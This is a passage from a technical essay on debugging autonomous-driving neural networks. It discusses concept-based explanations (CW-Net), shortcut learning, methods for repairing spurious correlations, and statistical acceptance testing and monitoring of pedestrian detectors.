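A self-driving car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", which suggested that nearby parked cars were the cause. To test this, the driver manually steered the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove on. This is good evidence against the driver's first idea, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, so moving the parked cars would have been a cleaner test.

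At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped at the same place, with almost the same speed and concept curves. On the researchers' measure of distance between curves, the two drives differed by 1.6 for speed and 1.12 for the concept, compared with more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

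An engineer who had accepted the driver's explanation might have spent weeks on how the car handles cones. Removing the cone showed that the car did not need it to brake there. A cone alone might still be enough to make the car brake, because a car can have two sufficient reasons to stop. To find out, the researchers would have had to put a cone somewhere else.

The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent throughout. After noticing this, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person. A rule-based backup system had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

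The screen showed only a low number, which could have come from missing planner inputs or a poor concept classifier. The researchers found the missing inputs by examining the planner afterwards. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* therefore overstates what the screen showed when it says the explanations revealed that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". That wording also suggests a perception fault, but more training images of cyclists would not have helped a planner that could not receive the information.

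### How accurate the concept labels were

CW-Net's concept classifier could have been poor. The preprint reports how well its concepts matched human labels on scenes not used in training. Recall is the share of labelled scenes that the classifier found, and precision is the share of its positive answers that matched the label. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

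| Concept | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 89% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Close to another vehicle | 81% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian | 84% | 3% | 0.07 |
| Stop sign | 84% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Close to cyclist | 42% | Below 0.5% | 0.00 |
| Average of all concepts | 77% | 23% | 0.31 |

The classifier found most of the labelled scenes mainly because it gave positive answers so often. Its overall accuracy for "pedestrian" was 44 percent, which, together with the figures in the table, implies that it reported the concept in roughly 57 percent of the scenes, although only about 2 percent had the label. The figures for "stop sign" are nearly the same. An engineer could hardly have used these two concepts, at least at the threshold used for the table, to tell whether the planner was responding to a pedestrian or a stop sign.

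The table may make the classifier look worse than it was. Precision tends to be low for rare categories, and some scenes with a pedestrian may not have been labeled as having one. A sharp rise in a value, like the one near the cone, can also be informative even if the value is often too high.

The published version may have a better classifier. MIT News reports that training on 130 million labelled scenes lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings, but the article gives no accuracy figures. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* says the supplement to the Nature paper still shows classification errors.

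### How far the causal claim reaches

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the planner's final scores depend only on the concept values. This is true of their main design, and saliency maps and written reasons don't guarantee it. But the design guarantees only that the concept values determine which candidate path the planner chooses.

According to a footnote in the preprint, the test with the parked cars used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original reward layer. The concept values had no influence on the path, so "close to another vehicle" was only a probe's output. The evidence that the parked cars mattered comes from the driver moving the car.

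The guarantee also doesn't cover the generator that proposes the paths. If every candidate path involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concept values are. This seems to have happened in a fourth event, which the researchers left out of their results. The car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, and the concept looked like the cause. Further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the generator, so the concept on the screen was not why the car braked. The researchers say the explanation did eventually lead them to this fault, which is a fair defence of CW-Net as a debugging tool.

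A harder problem is whether a concept's name correctly describes what its value measures. For the cone, the researchers argue that an explanation can be faithful even when the concept is wrong about the world, because the planner mistook the scene for one with a stopped vehicle and braked as a result. That argument works if the value really stands for stopped vehicles, but with a precision of 20 percent, it might stand for something broader, such as "a scene in which human drivers slow down". That broader concept would predict braking just as well, and an engineer looking for a falsely detected vehicle would be looking for the wrong thing. An engineer could test this by checking whether the value also rises at red lights and empty stop lines. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. CW-Net can report that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" but cannot explain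 why.

#### Leakage

Concept values can also carry information that their names do not mention. Researchers call this leakage. The invented crossing guard shows how it could happen. Suppose engineers rebuild the detector with a bottleneck of only two concepts, body parts and red octagon, and train it to reproduce the old class scores. The old network also used the crosswalk stripes, which added 0.9 to the score difference. There is no longer a concept for stripes, but training can get the same result by letting stripes raise the value for body parts from 0.6 to 0.9:

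score difference = 3.0 × 0.9 − 3.5 × 0.8 = −0.10

This equals the old network's score difference. If someone erases the crosswalk, the body value falls back to 0.6 and the difference to −1.00, which also matches the old network. The screen would show "body parts: 90%", and the label would depend on that value, but a third of the value would come from paint on the road. The engineers would conclude that they had removed the shortcut, even though the network would still be using it as part of the body value.

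Some evidence suggests leakage in CW-Net. Its new reward layer reproduced the original planner's choices with 94 to 95 percent accuracy, even though the concept labels were often wrong. Most of the concepts describe the scene, which is the same for every candidate path. A few describe the car's movement, such as left, right and stop, but they are too coarse to separate two similar paths. Small differences in the concept values probably carry the rest of the information the reward layer needs, and nobody reading the screen could interpret those differences.

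Two experiments would help settle this. Engineers could round the concept values to whole percentages before the reward layer uses them, and count how often the chosen path changes. They could also set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero by hand at the spot where the car braked, and see whether the planner still chooses to stop. This second experiment would test CW-Net's explanation, whereas removing the cone tested the driver's belief. Outsiders cannot run either experiment on Motional's planner, because the company has not released the trained model.

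As with concept whitening, what engineers learn from the altered planner may not apply to the original, because the two made different choices in about 5% of cases.

### Whether people changed their minds

In an online study for the preprint, 120 people in the United States watched videos of the three stops. One group also saw CW-Net's explanations, while the control group read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

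The average was 3.37 in the group with explanations and 5.46 in the control group, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The difference appeared for all three stops and was largest for the cyclist and smallest for the parked cars. People who saw the explanations were still only mildly sceptical of the driver's belief on average, since 3.37 is not far below the midpoint of 4.

The study measures whether people drop a belief when they hear of a different cause, but it cannot show that they do so because the new cause is correct. The control group's sentence mentioned no cause, so any specific, confident explanation might have worked equally well. The fourth event suggests this is a real concern, because the explanation again made a statistically significant difference even though it pointed to the wrong cause. Participants had rated the event before the researchers traced the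 braking to the generator.

The researchers did not ask whether participants agreed with the correct belief, because the explanation more or less stated it and participants might have just repeated it. That is reasonable, but a third group given a false explanation of the same kind would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being true.

The published studies seem to be better designed. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and that another analysed the answers of 99 participants. In the larger one, the researchers compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a stronger control than a general sentence about training. They measured how well people predicted the car's behaviour, which is better evidence of understanding than agreement with a statement, and found that the explanations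 helped, including in surprising situations. The recordings came from public roads, but a person was driving, so they do not show the planner in control.

None of this shows that explanations prevent crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios with one type of planner, and report that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres in two seconds. For now, the explanations are probably more useful to test drivers and engineers, who can repeat a drive or study a recording, than to someone who must immediately decide whether to brake.

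### Removing the suspected cause

The cyclist test shows how little a driver can learn from watching a car do the right thing. Suppose a driver is 90 percent sure that the planner allows for cyclists. If it does, the car always stops. If it doesn't, the backup still stops the car 98 times out of 100. (These figures are invented.) After ten safe stops, the driver should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98^10) = 0.917

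or about 92 percent sure. Ten successes have added less than two percentage points, because the car would almost certainly have stopped either way. In practice, most people would probably feel far more confident after ten safe stops in a row.

As a working rule, a car's correct action should not count as evidence that it acted for the right reason until someone has removed the suspected cause and checked whether the car still acts the same way. What to remove depends on the belief being tested. The driver believed the planner had stopped the car for the cyclist, but the backup system had. Removing the cyclist would have been misleading, because the car would presumably have driven on and the driver would have felt confirmed. Testing the belief about the planner required leaving the cyclist in place and checking what path the planner would have chosen without the backup.

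For a car that waits at a crossing guard with a stop paddle, the tests might look like this:

| Belief | What to remove | Result if the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| The car would wait for the guard without the paddle | The paddle | It still waits |
| The car obeys the paddle, whoever holds it | The guard, with the paddle left on a post | It still stops |
| The car does not need the crosswalk | The crosswalk | It still waits |
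| The planner allows for the guard | The emergency braking, in simulation | The planner still chooses a path that waits |

The first two beliefs can both be true, and a developer should want them to be. The car would then still stop if either the guard or the paddle were missing, so an engineer who removed only one might wrongly conclude that it has no influence. Removing both would show whether the car stops because of them or for some other reason, such as a fixed stop sign on the map.

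## Correcting the network and showing that the correction worked

If tests show that a network relies on crosswalk stripes to recognise a crossing guard, the best repair depends on which stage is at fault and what engineers already know about the fault.

| What the tests found | Repair to try first | What engineers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No layer holds usable information about people behind paddles | New training images | Many labelled images of guards in varied places |
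| The last layer receives good information about bodies but gives the stripes too much weight | Retraining the last layer | A small set of images with and without crosswalks, for every category |
| The influence of the stripes passes through a known layer | Removing or editing the concept there | Example images that isolate the concept |
| Both class scores are high, but the output has room for only one label | A new label scheme or filter | Agreement with the teams that use the labels |
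| The planner has no input for the object | A new planner input | Driving data to retrain and test the planner |
| The cause is unknown, or no repair is ready | A rule-based backup or a narrower operational design domain | A reliable way to recognise the situation |

Most of the experiments described here used image classifiers. A detector must also locate the object, so carmakers cannot assume they will get the same gains. Evidence more closely related to driving includes two repairs described in earlier sections: adding training images with cylinders for SMIRK, and switching off certain features in the driving model GTRS.

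### Changing the training data

Tesla's engineers used the tens of thousands of half-hidden stop signs they had collected from customers' cars to improve their model, then added the model to HydraNet, software that combined the outputs of 48 neural networks. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* gives no accuracy figures from before or after, so readers can't tell how much the images helped. A search model trained on known examples will also mostly find similar ones, and may miss a kind of sign that nobody has labelled yet.

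Adding images of an underrepresented group may not be enough to remove a shortcut. In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 pedestrians and 10,000 stop signs, 9,500 of the pedestrians and 500 of the stop signs are at crosswalks, so an object at a crosswalk is a pedestrian 95 percent of the time. If engineers add 9,000 pedestrians away from crosswalks, that figure stays at 95 percent because the set of images at crosswalks hasn't changed. They also have to add 9,000 stop signs at crosswalks, so that each combination of object and location has 9,500 examples and the presence of a crosswalk no longer predicts the category.

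To balance the data for his stop-sign detector, Hawkins merges the rare warning signs for particular wild animals into one category and discards some of the many speed-limit signs. He adds synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain, and has people check a random sample of the AI-generated images. Merging the animal signs is harmless if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but merging hand-held paddles with fixed stop signs would hide a difference that the planner may need.

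Engineers can also use explanations to decide which training images to generate. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) identified image regions that classifiers wrongly relied on, then used a generative model to produce new training images based on those regions. This made the classifiers rely less on such cues in three kinds of images. Nobody has to label the shortcut in every image, but the method needs a map that marks the right regions.

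*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests the simpler idea of replacing the background, using synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings. Most standard methods failed almost completely when the pairing of vehicle and setting changed. Background swapping matched the best of them in overall accuracy and was highly competitive on the worst-performing group. It did even better with perfect outlines of the vehicles. In a picture of the guard, a poor outline might cut off the paddle or leave some of the stripes under her feet.

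Removing training images can help too. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, selected informative images with and without the shortcut, without needing to know beforehand which images contained it. Classifiers trained on as little as 10 percent of the original data outperformed those repaired with other leading methods. A carmaker would have to check that the selection did not discard rare objects along with repetitive scenes.

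### Penalising forbidden evidence

Engineers can also keep the images and change what training rewards. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked annotators to mark pixels that should not matter, and penalised the network when its output was sensitive to them. Training minimises

L = −Σ y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_ni · ∂/∂x_ni Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_j²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where p_nk is the probability the network assigns to category k for image n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. In the second term, x_ni is the value of pixel i, and A_ni is 1 if an annotator marked that pixel as forbidden and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the network's weights θ_j small.

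The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images. When the researchers marked every square as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level of a network trained without squares.

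Marking pixels takes work. In a test with tiny coloured pictures, the researchers needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5 percent of the training set, but only 50 when they included marked examples in every step of training. For crosswalks, a developer might get the marks from a network that already outlines road markings.

The penalty strength, λ₁, is hard to choose by validation accuracy because ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

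The formula has a weakness for close decisions such as the guard's. With only two categories and a softmax output, the derivative in the second term becomes

(1 − 2p) · ∂d/∂x

where p is the pedestrian probability and d is the score difference. For the invented guard, p is 0.475, so the factor is 0.05. Squaring it makes the penalty 400 times weaker than a penalty on the score difference itself. The formula would therefore do little about the stripes in the very case where they can decide the label. Penalising the gradient of d directly should avoid this, but the researchers did not test penalties for individual categories.

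A network that stops using one shortcut may start using another. Either of two rules could sort the tiny coloured pictures, one based on the corners and one on the top row, and the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top row. Both rules were valid for those pictures, but a detector that could no longer use crosswalk stripes might switch to another shortcut, such as the guard's reflective vest.

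The gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the marked pixels, so erasing the whole crosswalk could still change the label. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) also object, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, that a penalty on explanations does not guarantee a better network, because other researchers had shown that training can change a network's explanations almost arbitrarily while leaving its predictions the same.

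Engineers can add another classification head or a parallel network that learns the shortcut, instead of penalising particular pixels. They train the main network to ignore what the added component captures. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) lists several methods of this kind.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They trained one network on images in which the background always matched the bird. In its worst group of test images, it classified only 38.4 percent of the birds correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that figure rose to 94 percent. The network had learned to recognise the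 birds, but its last layer gave the backgrounds too much weight.

Their repair takes four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, such as water birds on land and water birds on water.
3. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
4. Train a new last layer on the balanced set.

To use more of their data, they repeated the last step ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the resulting weights. The table shows two of their results.

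| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond or other hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The averages fell because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data, where most birds appeared against their usual background. The background was a useful clue for those birds, and the new layer used it less.

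For the invented guard, retraining the last layer means changing the weights in the first section's table. Setting the stripe weights to zero would be a poor repair. The table gives the guard's pedestrian score, with its sigmoid value in brackets. The detector reports a label if its sigmoid value is at least 0.70.

| Last layer | With crosswalk | Without crosswalk | Post instead of guard, with crosswalk |
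|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.15 (0.90) | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.95 (0.72) |
| Stripe weights set to zero | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.80 (0.69) | −0.40 (0.40) |
| Stripe weights zero, pedestrian weight for body parts raised from 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.40 (0.80) | 1.40 (0.80) | −0.40 (0.40) |

Setting the stripe weights to zero stops the network from using the shortcut, but the network then fails to report the guard even on a crosswalk. To detect her, it must also give more weight to her body. Training on balanced images can make both changes together, because it rewards correct labels and not merely ignoring the stripes.

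This repair works only if the information reaches the last layer. In the researchers' hardest artificial test, where an easy cue always matched the label and the proper feature was much more complex, they could not recover it well. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes that networks can discard important information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky instead trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst group on several standard tests. Engineers could find out beforehand which version they need by probing the detector's later layers.

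Retraining one layer also cannot always match full retraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, the share of answers that followed shape instead of texture rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on such images achieves 81 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0 percent to 65.1 percent with last-layer retraining and to 60.3 percent with full training.

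The experiments covered image and text classifiers. In a detector, engineers could retrain the layer that computes class scores without changing the layer that positions the boxes. But the new scores would also change which boxes remain after duplicate removal, so an apparently small repair could affect every object in the scene.

### Removing or editing a concept

If a concept vector such as the one for crosswalks identifies the shortcut in some layer, engineers can remove that direction from the activations. Anders and colleagues do this by inserting a step after the layer:

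a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

Here a is the list of activations, v is the concept vector with length 1, and z is the average activation for images without the concept. The step gives every image the same value along v and leaves all other directions unchanged. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that v contains only the unwanted concept.

That assumption can fail badly. The crosswalk vector in the earlier example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), partly represents body parts. The guard's activations are 0.6 for body parts, 0.8 for the octagon and 0.9 for the stripes. If z is zero along v, the step changes these to about −0.05, 0.80 and 0.04, which removes the body-part signal along with the crosswalk signal. Her pedestrian score falls from 2.15 to −0.44, far below the threshold.

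Anders and colleagues also describe a version that retrains the network. They add the unwanted cue to images of all categories, or to the activations, so that it no longer predicts any one category. They first tested this on images of digits, colouring a fifth of the training images for one digit. When every test image had that colour, accuracy for some networks fell to 10 percent. After further training with the colour in every category, all the networks scored close to their usual 99 percent.

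The results on photographs were less consistent. When the researchers added cues directly to the images, retraining helped with a jigsaw pattern but made almost no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. Adding concept vectors to the activations worked better. The best layer for this was the input for the simple jigsaw pattern and a much later layer for mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, neither the repaired network nor the comparison network learned to ignore the whole pattern, apparently because the vector did not represent it well.

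The researchers used the same vector to retrain the network and to add the cue to the test activations, so a vector that described the wrong thing could still produce high scores in these later tests. They compared saliency maps to check for this. For a crosswalk, engineers can check more directly by erasing the real stripes from test images.

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) replaced one concept with another. They wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snow, so they took a photograph of a police van, covered the road with snow texture, and edited one layer to treat the snow as it had treated the road. The layer's weights W change to

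W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ d)ᵀ

The vector d is the main direction of the snow's activations just before the layer. The matrix C describes the layer's other inputs, which helps keep the edit from changing the layer's outputs for them. The software chooses Λ so that the layer's output for snow is as close as possible to its output for road before the edit.

The correction, made with this single edited photograph, reduced errors on real pictures of several kinds of vehicles in snow, while ordinary further training on the same photograph did not. Accuracy fell slightly on 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, from 92.27 to 91.05 percent, or three images. In a larger set of artificial tests, correcting the network with three examples from one category often reduced errors in other categories by more than 20 percentage points. Further training on the same examples usually caused more errors in other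 categories than it corrected.

Engineers have to know which concept to edit and what should replace it. Making bare asphalt look like a crosswalk to the network would raise the guard's score away from crosswalks, but it would also raise a post's score. Making crosswalks look like bare asphalt would remove the shortcut, but a car that uses the same backbone to find crosswalks might then stop finding them. Santurkar and colleagues, who tested only classifiers, give a similar warning about categories for which snow is essential.

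### Repairs outside the network's weights

If the network gives both of the guard's labels high scores, changing the output can be enough. Engineers can replace the softmax with sigmoid outputs, run duplicate removal separately for each category, or add a label for a person who holds a sign. A new label, however, requires annotators to review old images again and will have few examples at first. The prediction module and planner must also be able to handle it. If they have only received one label per object, a second could make them treat the guard as two obstacles.

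When the planner lacks an input, such as the cyclist features in the CW-Net study, engineers instead have to add it and then retrain the planner.

Rule-based backups can limit the harm while engineers work on the cause. For example, a rule might slow the car for any solid object in its path that is taller than half a metre, however the network labels it. Such a rule can make the car brake for harmless objects, and it does not treat a paddle as a signal to wait. It may also hide the original fault from anyone who only watches how the car behaves.

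A backup helps most when it fails in different situations from the network. Suppose the network misses 6 percent of people in some group and the backup misses 10 percent. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.6 percent. If both use the same camera and the backup misses half of the people the network misses, together they miss 3 percent. Developers therefore have to test the backup on the scenes where the network fails.

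Developers can also keep the car away from conditions it cannot handle. As Hawkins explains, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its intended inputs, so that the team responsible for the larger system can respond. His stop-sign detector reached the required precision in the test only up to a haze level of 0.5. A developer could exclude thicker haze, but the car would need a reliable way to measure it. To avoid crossing guards, the car could stay away from school crossings when guards are working. No such restriction works for people away from crosswalks, because they may step into almost any street.

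### Whether the trade is acceptable

As an example of a successful repair, suppose that engineers balance the training data, retrain the network and repeat the hypothetical test of 10,000 pedestrians.

| Where the pedestrian is | Pedestrians | Missed before | Missed after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crosswalk | 9,500 | 95 | 114 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Away from a crosswalk | 500 | 100 | 30 | 20% | 6% |
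| All | 10,000 | 195 | 144 | 1.95% | 1.44% |

After the repair, the true miss rate away from crosswalks is probably between 4.2 and 8.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The improvement from 20 percent is far too large to be due to chance. But the network still misses people away from crosswalks about five times as often as it does near them.

It is less clear that the network became worse near crosswalks. If the two results came from separate sets of 9,500 pedestrians, a difference of 19 misses could easily be chance. If both networks were tested on the same pedestrians, engineers should count how many each network missed that the other found, because different counts can produce the same totals of 95 and 114 misses. If the new network misses 19 people the old one found and finds nobody the old one missed, the decline is almost certainly real. If it misses 60 people the old one found and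 finds 41 the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

The benefit of the repair depends on where people cross. If q is the share of pedestrians away from crosswalks, the repaired network misses fewer people overall when

1.2(1 − q) + 6q < 1.0(1 − q) + 20q

which is true whenever q is above about 1.4 percent. In the test set it is 5 percent. On a street where half the pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk, the overall miss rate would fall from 10.5 to 3.6 percent.

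Fewer misses do not necessarily mean less harm, because missing a pedestrian on a fast road is more dangerous than missing one at a crosswalk where the car has already slowed down based on its map. But pedestrians at a crosswalk may have the right of way and expect the car to stop. The table also omits false detections, and a network that reports more people may also make the car brake for posts more often.

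The engineers who trained the network should not decide alone whether this trade is acceptable, since they cannot judge its effect on the whole car and have an interest in finishing the repair. The team responsible for vehicle safety should set a limit for each group before it sees the results, and a regulator should be able to examine its reasons. Hawkins describes a similar choice between missed and falsely detected stop signs. The developers in his example choose the network with the best trade-off and record their justification. The record lets others challenge the choice, which may still be wrong.

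In this example, I would expect a safety team to prefer the repaired network to the old one.

It could still refuse to release either, because a 6 percent miss rate may be too high for any street where people cross freely.

### Accepting the repair

If a network detects the pedestrian in every one of n independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.) To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent encounters with no misses.

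An acceptance test for the guard might have these steps:

1. Fix the network version and write down the limits for passing.
2. Repeat the counterfactual tests from the model requirement on 299 new scenes.
3. Repeat the stage tests, from the proposed boxes to the planner's chosen path.
4. Look for new shortcuts.
5. Rerun the old tests for every category, including tests for false detections.
6. Update the safety case.
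7. Release the network with a plan for monitoring it.

The scenes in step 2 must be new because the engineers used the old ones to find the fault and design the repair. Hawkins has people outside the development team create the verification data, including combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The old scenes remain useful for step 5.

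A team that keeps testing networks until one passes can accept a faulty network by chance, even if every test uses new scenes. If a team tests five networks that each fail in 1 percent of scenes, and gives each its own 299 new scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single network. The team should therefore use other data to choose one candidate before the final test, and report every attempt at that test.

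The stage tests matter because a repair can move the fault to another stage. If retraining raises the scores for both the guard and the paddle, more boxes reach duplicate removal, which may now delete the guard's box even though it caused no trouble before.

Step 4 is the hardest, since nobody can list every possible shortcut. Fixing one may also strengthen others, as described in the title of a paper cited in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), "Shortcuts come in multiples where mitigating one amplifies others". For the guard, engineers can start with cues that often accompany her, such as a reflective vest, a school sign or a group of children. They can remove each in turn and compare the results with those of the old network to see whether any cue has gained influence. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches for cues that nobody has named. It trains a small detector to find several directions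 in a network's activations that act as shortcuts, then uses them to guide retraining. Engineers would still have to work out what each direction represents and test the method on a driving detector.

The updated safety case should state what changed, which claim the new evidence supports, and what remains wrong. In the pedestrian example, the claim "the network recognises pedestrians wherever they cross" would still be false. A defensible claim would include the miss rate for each group, with its interval, and the other parts of the car that reduce the remaining risk. Priyadershi and colleagues link such updates to clause 14.5 of ISO/PAS 8800. They also derive from ISO 21448 a requirement that investigators classify each triggering condition as known or previously unknown. A guard away from a crosswalk is now a known condition, so if the network misses another one, the team should question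 the repair.

### Monitoring in service

After release, the developer should count how often its cars encounter the triggering condition as well as how often they fail. Otherwise, a drop in failures after a repair like Waymo's for school buses could mean only that the cars encountered fewer buses.

The car's software can find some of the network's misses afterwards. If the network labels a person correctly at 15 metres, the tracker can follow her back through earlier frames, and the software can check how far away she was when the label first appeared. Disagreements between camera and lidar can reveal other misses, and flickering labels can point to uncertain cases, as they did at Tesla. None of these methods finds a person whom every sensor missed in every frame, so people also have to review a random sample of recordings.

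If the cars record 2,000 pedestrians away from crosswalks each month and the miss rate is still 6 percent, the developer should expect about 120 misses. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 152, so a higher count should trigger an investigation. The cause might be a new software version, a new city or a season in which people wear different clothes. Crossing guards are much rarer, so waiting for a statistical alarm would take too long. A single confirmed miss of a guard should keep the cars away from staffed school crossings until the team has found the cause.
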